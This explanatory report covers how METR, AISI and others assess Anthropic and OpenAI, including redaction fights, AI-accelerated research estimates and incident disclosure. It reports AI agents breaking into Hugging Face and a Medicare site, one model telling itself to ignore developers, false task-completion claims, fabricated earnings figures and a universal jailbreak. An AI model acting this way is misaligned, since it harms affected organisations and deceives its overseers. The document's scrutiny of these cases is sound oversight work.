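METR could solve much of the problem by naming the companies at the start, as researchers register drug trials in advance. Anthropic had allowed something similar for the March review. Anthropic could veto the review, but METR could tell the public at any point that it was working on one, so people could have noticed if the review never appeared.

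METR let companies leave quietly partly to protect its relationships with them, and some might have refused to join otherwise. A company that suspects it will do badly has good reason to decline if its exit would be made public. Naming the participants would therefore work best if METR also named the companies that declined, which could strain those relationships further. Four of the leading developers took part under this arrangement and stayed to the end.

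METR's promise not to reveal that a company has left also limits what it can say when none has. If it announced after one round that every company had stayed, readers could infer from the lack of such an announcement after the next round that one had left. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and it wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

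### How people interpret silence

Grossman, Milgrom and Dye assumed that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game. One player chose whether to disclose private information, and a second player had to act on whatever the first disclosed. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the second players to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many of the second players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

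When readers are too trusting, companies can gain from silence even if everyone knows the evidence exists. Suppose every company has a report, but half of readers think a silent company is average, with a score of 1/2, while the other half interpret silence correctly. Companies scoring below 1/3 will then stay silent. Their average score is 1/6, as the careful readers assume, so the average estimate across all readers is 1/3, the midpoint between 1/6 and 1/2. Having half of readers too trusting therefore produces the same cut-off as having a quarter of companies without a report.

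Playing a laboratory game is very different from reading a technical report, and a regulator may be more suspicious than the players were. But readers of the four-company report also get less feedback than the players did. If a company had left the pilot, readers would probably never find out, so they could not learn from having trusted too much.

An article on the economics site VoxEU argues that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. For readers who reach it, METR's footnote does this by explaining that a company could have left for any reason.

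### From a veto to limited redactions

METR's terms with the companies changed considerably between March and October 2026.

| | Anthropic review, March | Four-company report, May | Access to Anthropic, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a company block publication? | Yes | No, but it could withdraw from the assessment | No |
| What could a company remove? | Sensitive information | Any non-public information about itself | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance |
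| What could readers learn about removals? | METR could disclose that there were some | METR noted those it considered highly relevant | METR can say whether it thinks they were justified |

METR said in March that Anthropic had a veto because the two organisations were still piloting the review process. METR hoped to limit the company's control to redactions in future.

Even when a company can't veto a report, the evaluator may soften it to keep companies willing to cooperate. In August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that the two groups changed the investigation's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that, apart from redacting non-public information, they had removed nothing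 important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that their decisions about the text were influenced by a worry that other developers would be deterred from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic had apparently become more flexible by 8 October.

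Anthropic replied that the sources' account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not seeking approval over full reports. It said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

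The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to bar evaluators from working inside more than one company at a time. This would protect secrets but make it harder for the same people to assess several companies at once.

Anthropic announced METR's new access on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it would give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors.

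Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may challenge them publicly as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. An unjustified redaction could bring Anthropic bad publicity, which gives it a reason to request fewer redactions.

METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. A company's lawyers often become involved after a serious incident, so legal privilege could cover some of the most relevant documents. In the May report, METR judged that monitoring the companies' agents was likely to work, partly because information about the models' architecture showed that they could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, where a monitor could read them. METR would need at least this information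 about a new model to reach the same conclusion. It may get it, since CNA mentions restrictions only on "certain model architecture details".

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority, because bank examiners work for a regulator, while Anthropic invited METR in.

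Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review, so SecureBio has to criticise a company that will later decide how much access it gets. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter in September asking for evaluators to have independent control over their findings and protection from retaliation.

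The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It promised to describe the limits of its own work at Anthropic. On 20 October, METR published its review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report. It published its review of another section, about automated research, on 5 November.

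## METR's report on AI-assisted research at Anthropic, November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published two documents about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. One reviewed what the company had told the public in August, and the other gave a new estimate based on 11 weeks of work with internal data. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that the August account had understated the acceleration. But before the estimate was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

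The rate matters for safety because AI that helps with research can help build its successor, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement (RSI). Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each new model could then arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to check that it is safe before it starts work on the next.

### What Anthropic said in August and September

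On 14 August, Anthropic published its second risk report, which is 186 pages long and covers February to July 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems. It also wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace.

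A doubling is also the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Rodriguez writes that by the time Anthropic reaches that threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its own AI development. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic did show its models' abilities growing faster than linearly in the August report, though short of "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

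Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to measure further improvement. METR had already found in May that the section on this risk in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

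Anthropic was candid about other bad news in the August report. For example, it disclosed that for 11 months it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. Zvi thought the company had revealed much that it did not have to, and counted this in its favour "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

Anthropic gave figures for the speed-up in two later system cards. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a speed-up of 1.5 times or more. The figure in the Claude Haiku 5.5 card was about 1.7 times.

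| Account | How much faster |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | Significantly faster, but not believed to be twice as fast as without AI |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
| METR's report, November | About 1.9 times on benchmarks |

These figures are consistent with one another. "Not yet twice as fast" could describe a speed-up of 10 or 90 per cent, and a reader who assumed the lower figure in August would have been badly surprised in November. The lowest answer in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees was similarly broad.

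### What METR saw and measured

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The company gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of how efficiently it trained them. Anthropic also shared the results of staff surveys and figures on computing power, spending on AI agents, and how much code the company and some of its research teams produced. METR staff interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees on a wide range of topics agreed in advance, excluding the most sensitive ones.

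Anthropic refused a small number of METR's requests for data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as saying its "pipeline of information" was "relatively narrow". Zvi reports that METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, whom it considered the best informed on the subject. The two researchers collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. METR could hardly have done the job without them, but it depended heavily on employees of the company it was assessing.

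In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani), METR compared the past year's progress on benchmarks with that of the two years before it. Its main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

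The index measures only part of research progress, so METR's overall judgement was less precise. METR judged that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

The estimate depends on models that the public has never used. METR calls three of them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, codenames that Anthropic provided. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. Zvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have seen a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included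 newer, unreleased models.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI, but it was very unsure of the number. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration in late 2025, but that these could not explain why it had lasted.

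In informal Slack polls, employees gave much higher figures for their own work. Users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that figure. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

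Suppose half the time in a research project goes on staff work and half on waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the staff work 12 times as fast but doesn't shorten the waiting, the project takes 1/2 + 1/24 of its former time, or about 54 per cent, which makes it only about 1.85 times as fast.

The same distinction applies to a calculation that METR researcher Thomas Kwa made in the organization's *Notes* in July. Anthropic had said publicly that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implied coding agents alone had more than doubled individual researchers' output. The calculation gave outsiders reason to suspect a large effect before the August report, but they could not use it to work out the company's overall rate of progress.

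### What METR was unsure about

METR thought its estimate of the acceleration could be too high because the index concentrates on tasks with easily checked answers. Models may be improving more slowly at vaguer work, such as choosing a research question. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. But the estimate could be too low, since some growth rates had risen again recently and the index had sometimes understated how useful new models were in practice.

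METR's least certain finding was that it saw no sign that limits on computing power, data, experiments or new ideas would stop further progress in the next 12 months. METR said it was not confident in this finding because its view of these limits had changed several times as it received more detailed information. That is a good reason to read the finding cautiously, especially since Anthropic had withheld some of what METR asked for.

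According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report, most of the METR staff on the project had come to believe that the rate had roughly doubled, but they still disagreed considerably. Zvi writes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's estimate deserves somewhat more weight because it went against what its staff had expected.

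### Whether Anthropic had reached its threshold

Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Whether she is right depends partly on how much of the acceleration has to come from AI.

With the earlier rate of progress set at 1, the current rate is 1.9. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase, it adds 0.72 and other causes add 0.18, so progress without AI would be running at 1.18. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives about 1.6, so on METR's central estimates AI has made research about 60 per cent faster than it would otherwise be. For AI alone to double the pace at the same 80 per cent share, the overall rate would have to be about 2.7 times the earlier one, which is near the top of METR's confidence interval.

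On that reading, Anthropic's August statement that research was not going twice as fast as it would without AI could have been true even in October. But Anthropic's policy also covers a model that would *contribute* to a doubling of the pace, and Cotra has the better case under that wording. The calculation understates the effect a little, because staff already had some help from AI in the baseline period. An overall rate of 1.9, with an interval that includes 2, is too close to the threshold for anyone to say confidently that Anthropic is below it.

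The answer affects what outsiders will see, because crossing the threshold triggers Anthropic's duty to have heavily redacted risk reports reviewed.

### The public and private versions of the August report

To review the August report, METR read its public and private versions and other unpublished data. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in an Associated Press story on KSL.

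METR had three sources for this judgement. The Associated Press does not report whether the private version gave a higher estimate than the public one. If it did, Anthropic's cleared employees had more accurate information than the public, and "not yet twice as fast" was a half-truth. If both versions gave the same estimate, Anthropic's staff had probably misjudged the rate, much as they had misjudged the pressure on Claude's chain of thought in the pilot review.

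Later data explain at least part of the gap between the August and November reports. Two of the three internal models finished training after July, the last month the August report covered. An acceleration that began in October 2025 would also have been hard to measure by the following summer, when there were fewer models to plot. Even with the later models, METR's interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so an August estimate would probably have been less certain.

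But this does not fully excuse the August report. METR wrote about acceleration "that was occurring", so it meant that Anthropic had understated the rate at the time, not merely that the rate rose afterwards. Model 2 finished training in July, so Anthropic may have had some of its scores before it published the report. If the evidence was too thin to measure the rate, Anthropic had better grounds to say it could not tell whether research had doubled in speed than to say it believed its speed had not doubled.

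There is also good evidence that Anthropic did not deliberately hide the acceleration. METR began work on 12 August, two days before the risk report came out, and a company trying to hide it would be unlikely to open its records to an outside evaluator that week. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

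### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information in it. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. These terms let Anthropic redact more than the terms it announced in October for METR's employee-level access.

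Anthropic used its right to redact the report, and METR wrote that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Rodriguez notes that this included most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. Zvi adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can see METR's finding but not how METR reached it.

METR marked the redactions well. The public report opened with a statement about them, and a table listed which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR said that the table or the surrounding text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had removed. Readers can therefore tell where the argument depends on evidence they cannot see, which they could not do with the August report.

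The marks do not replace the evidence, however. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. An independent economist with the same data might have settled on 1.4 or 2.5, and a government would draw very different conclusions from those two numbers about how long it had to prepare.

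### McCandlish's reasons

McCandlish, who is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He gave two reasons for not disclosing exactly what was driving the speed-up: the information was "commercially sensitive", and publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger that worried METR.

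The second reason is plausible for much of the missing material. If Anthropic has found a way round a shortage of training data, for instance, describing it could help every competitor. This reason is also consistent with the public call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 12 September, while METR was still at work, for the industry to slow the pace at which it improves AI. A company that wants this has reason to withhold methods that would help its rivals move faster, though some critics saw a contradiction between Amodei's call and Anthropic's own acceleration.

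The commercial reason for the redactions is stronger for details of how Anthropic is speeding up its research than for how much faster it is going. The Associated Press reports that the redactions limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates of the acceleration. A separate figure for each stage of training would show rivals where the gains are, but a narrower range for the overall rate would tell them very little. The commercial reason could also be used to withhold almost anything about a company's research, including facts that were merely embarrassing.

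Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can tell which side of this line each redaction falls on. METR could say that its findings depended on removed evidence, but Zvi's account of METR's rights does not mention a right to say whether the removals were justified.

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. His agreement is some confirmation, because he knows the data and METR had criticised his company's earlier account. But he also wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, so he did not endorse a particular number. METR and Anthropic both have the full text, but neither can check it independently, because METR wrote the report and Anthropic supplied the evidence.

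A reader bound to secrecy could check the report without revealing anything to competitors. Zvi suggests that Congress should want to see the full version, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that it subpoena Anthropic. McCandlish's objections are to informing rivals, so they count for little against disclosure to Congress, provided it could keep the material secret. The redactions kept the evidence from legislators too only because everyone outside the company received the same public text.

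McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its rate of progress, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. To answer METR's criticism, Anthropic would need to explain what it knew in August and whether it told its cleared employees more than it told the public. It could do this without revealing any research methods. It could also settle the dispute over the threshold by stating whether a doubling has to come from AI alone.

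### What an investor would need to know

When METR published its findings, Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. The Associated Press said the offering could be the largest ever. Under securities law, a commercially sensitive fact can also be material to someone deciding whether to buy shares.

The rate of progress could raise or lower the share price. An investor might pay more for a company whose research had doubled in speed, or less for one close to a threshold that requires stricter security and might attract new regulation. METR's report made the overall estimate public before the planned sale, so the estimate was already part of the "total mix" of information that courts consider. But a share price depends more on how long the acceleration will last than on the past year's rate, and Anthropic's redactions include METR's analysis of what might slow the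 company down.

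## OpenAI: what its board, outside testers and a government were told

Readers of METR's November report could see where Anthropic had removed evidence, but OpenAI's directors had no such warning in 2023 when, according to one of them, the chief executive gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In 2026 British government testers could not confirm that OpenAI had fixed a flaw they had found. That year the Australian government learned, 12 weeks late, that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare website.

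### The board, 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors gave no examples. Altman returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

One of those three, Helen Toner, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well those processes worked. The journalist Keach Hagey described an example in the Wall Street Journal in 2025. Altman told directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that it had approved only one.

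OpenAI's new board relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the findings. The lawyers concluded that the old board acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, repeated this conclusion in response to Toner's interview.

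WilmerHale's published conclusion is compatible with Toner's account. It concerns why the board acted, while she was describing what the board had been told. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive because he misinforms them about safety checks, without believing that any product is dangerous. The lawyers may also have examined her claim, but the public has only the summary.

Ilya Sutskever, another of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified in October 2025 in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. He confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Much of his material came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and he acknowledged that he had not checked some of it with the people concerned. His testimony shows that the directors had a detailed reason to distrust Altman, but it is weak evidence about the safety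 processes. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also alleges that Altman repeatedly lied to board members. It is a campaign document against OpenAI's restructuring, so it deserves less weight than the directors' accounts.

OpenAI's restructuring went ahead, but the nonprofit that oversees the company kept full control over safety and security, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics. The coalition argues that the nonprofit must therefore answer for how OpenAI handled its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The nonprofit's directors can do that only if staff tell them accurately what happened.

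### GPT-5.5 and the repair nobody outside could confirm

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's hacking ability and the safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from exploiting it. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders, but the result still made the safeguards important.

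AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that got the model to answer every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then made several updates, but AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI gave the same account.

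OpenAI had hired outside red-teamers to attack the safeguards. As further evidence that the repair worked, it reported that the final configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks "from these campaigns". That wording does not cover AISI's jailbreak, which OpenAI described separately. OpenAI also wrote that later configurations better resisted "previously observed jailbreak strategies", which may or may not include AISI's. Even if they do, blocking old attacks is not enough to show that the repair worked, as in the example of the invented filter.

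Evidence about one configuration does not apply to the next because the safeguards work together. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower monitor decides which answers to block. Changing any of these can fix one weakness and create another. AISI's successful attack proved that the earlier configuration was weak but could not show whether the updated one was. Boeing's late flight tests with the less powerful version of MCAS had the same limitation.

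A short retest would not have settled whether the updates worked, either. Suppose testers find a new jailbreak at a constant rate, taking six hours on average. If the updates had achieved nothing, a second six-hour test would find no jailbreak about 37 per cent of the time (e^−1). If they had made jailbreaks three times as hard to find, it would find none about 72 per cent of the time (e^(−1/3)). Finding none in six hours would therefore only about double the odds that the updates had worked. Finding none in 24 hours would multiply those odds by about 14.

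Other results for GPT-5.5 show that a finding about one version may not hold for the next. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave several models an impossible programming task. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed it in 29 per cent of trials, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4. Apollo did not think this substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

A model's settings can also affect its safety results. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but uses more computation for each answer, and OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, however, GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' 80 per cent once refusals were excluded, while Pro scored 81.67 per cent. OpenAI reported Pro's score in a sentence but left it off the chart. The difference did not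 affect safeguards, because OpenAI already treated the model as high risk in biology.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. This is slightly too strong because, as the article acknowledges, OpenAI also monitored users and could ban them. But OpenAI was the only source for the claim that the final safeguards held. The company deserves credit for disclosing the failed verification, which readers would otherwise have had to learn about from AISI.

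OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group received an internal version of the safeguards report and then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI did not disclose whether the group knew at the time that AISI had been unable to verify the repair. If it knew, it could have asked for a delay of a few days so that AISI could test a working version.

### The Hugging Face breach: July and August accounts

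In its first account of the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reported that its agents had acted on their own to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. OpenAI later added that the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

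In a full technical report published in late August, OpenAI now wrote that the main cause had been an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The public had less information about that model than about a released one. OpenAI also conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation at about the same time. METR counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It thought their main motive was to learn how the test would be scored, not to steal the answers. A developer might stop agents that want to copy the answers by moving the answers out of reach, but agents that want to understand the scoring could misbehave in any test that hides it.

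None of this proves that OpenAI was dishonest in July. It had only recently recognised its own models' role, and a first account is bound to change. But a reader who stopped following the story in July would have had a less complete idea of which model was responsible, and probably the wrong idea of why it acted as it did.

To count the messages and infer a motive from them, METR must have had extensive records of what the agents wrote. In July it had asked for much broader access, with investigators able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. OpenAI's announced assessment was narrower, covering "the model behavior observed during the incident". Transcripts can show what agents did and how they explained it, but investigators need the training data to find out whether training had rewarded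 similar behaviour. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and it described its August investigation as brief.

OpenAI had also worked with the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the attack. CrowdStrike advised OpenAI, whereas METR and Redwood reported separately, though OpenAI's feedback influenced how they wrote their report.

OpenAI later said that it had disclosed the Hugging Face breach the next day, according to SiliconANGLE. That can only mean the day after it recognised its models' role. OpenAI could not have disclosed that role before knowing about it, but "the next day" leaves out the time it took to find out. The Decoder puts that discovery at least a week after the first problematic behaviour, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

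### The Medicare portal: omission by delay

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched records of billions of agent runs for similar cases. It found that in June an agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI has said it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information.

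Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which a minister released to parliament on 23 November at Senator Fatima Payman's request. The messages show three periods when someone who needed the information did not have it.

| Period in 2026 (Australian time) | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Apparently nobody, until OpenAI's review found the breach |
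| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 September to about 19 September | Nine days | OpenAI and, from 11 September, Services Australia, but not the prime minister's office |

OpenAI may have known for longer than 29 days, since its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August at the latest. During that time, OpenAI published its technical report on Hugging Face, and the Australian government had no reason to suspect that it was another victim.

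A delay is a form of silent omission until the information is sent, and sending it later cannot undo the effects. For those 29 days, Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, could not close a security hole that OpenAI knew about, look for other intruders who might have used it, or decide what to tell the public. The agency had a problem to fix, so a short warning in August would have helped it more than a complete account in September.

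The email was fairly candid. OpenAI wrote that one of its models had found a way into the server without a password, listed what the model had read there, and offered evidence and a briefing. But it sent the email to an address where the public reports security flaws, and called the matter a "security vulnerability". Staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and then treated it as a possible flaw to verify, which was reasonable for a message in that inbox. As at the FAA, the information reached the right organisation but not the people who needed it to make a decision.

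The government caused some of the delay. Services Australia had the email for nine days before the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it, but OpenAI had waited more than three times as long before sending it. The documents also show that officials worried the company would announce the breach before they did.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach in late September. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying that the response "was not good enough" and that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". This suggests OpenAI had waited to learn more. Checking a finding before reporting it is sensible when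 a false alarm would do serious harm, but a warning marked as unconfirmed would have caused Services Australia very little trouble.

Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. He supported mandatory reporting of breaches, and described the Australian ones as accidental and "not super sophisticated". Even if that is true, it is not very reassuring, because OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice one of them.

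### Research finding or security incident?

OpenAI had been slow to disclose another episode that summer, in which its agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relays a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about the episode for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. A spokesperson said OpenAI's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation.

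OpenAI said it had treated the wiki posts as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. It had usually regarded misalignment as a research question and reported it in publications such as system cards. It treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, for which its procedure included prompt disclosure. The explanation is believable, since security teams and researchers have different habits. But it means that who heard about an event, and when, depended on how OpenAI's staff classified it, even though that classification matters little to the owner of an affected website.

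### The disclosure process of September 2026

On 16 September OpenAI announced a new process in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It had often waited to combine several cases in one report, or added them to the next model's system card.

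Any employee can now flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to investigate and publish it. They put each case on one of three tracks.

| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Those that need little further investigation | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Those that need more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, generally those involving third parties | No fixed date |

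*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI may issue a first notice before an investigation ends, but that security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. Responsible disclosure is a good reason to wait, because it usually means giving the owner of a vulnerable system time to fix it before the public hears about it.

The deadlines are strict for simpler cases, but there are none for the cases most likely to harm someone else. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slow track, which has no deadline, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare breach would probably have gone there too, so the limit of 12 business days would not have applied. If it had, counting from 12 August, it would have expired on 28 August, 13 days before OpenAI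 emailed Services Australia. Kwon's later promise to notify affected parties at once would help victims more than the September deadlines.

OpenAI published six case reports with the framework. In one, an unreleased model had written instructions to itself to ignore its developers' messages, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another, a model could not find some earnings figures, so it made them up and presented them as real. OpenAI described the six as behaviour observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025, 11 months before. Both could be right if OpenAI discovered the October incident long after it happened.

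The six reports left out the Medicare breach, although it had happened within the six months and OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. Withholding the details was justified because the agency was still checking the flaw, but OpenAI could have told readers, without putting the agency at risk, that it had left out at least one case involving a third party. Without such a note, readers could easily have assumed that the six reports covered the worst recent cases.

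The reports also did not show how often agents misbehave, and OpenAI warned readers not to use them to estimate this. The six published cases give a very different impression from California's complaint, which cites more than 80 losses of control, although OpenAI's lawyers may count incidents differently from its researchers.

OpenAI's most useful commitment is its aim to disclose "behaviour that challenges a claim in a published safety assessment", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures*. For example, OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.5 system card that it had no evidence that the model had the long-range autonomy needed to sabotage internal research. If GPT-5.5 later worked independently for days on such a project, the commitment would call for a public report, even if nobody had been harmed. SB 53 imposes no general duty to disclose such behaviour.

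The rule can only be applied by someone who knows both the claim and the new behaviour, and nobody at the FAA knew both in the case of MCAS. The rule also works best when the claim is precise. OpenAI had already defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex against the SB 53 complaint by saying that its own framework was ambiguous. Staff who read a safety assessment as loosely could decide that new behaviour did not challenge it.

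Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project, which made that complaint. Before the framework appeared, he told Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits". He pointed out that existing US transparency laws would not cover events like the wiki posts, and wanted legislators to expand those laws. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

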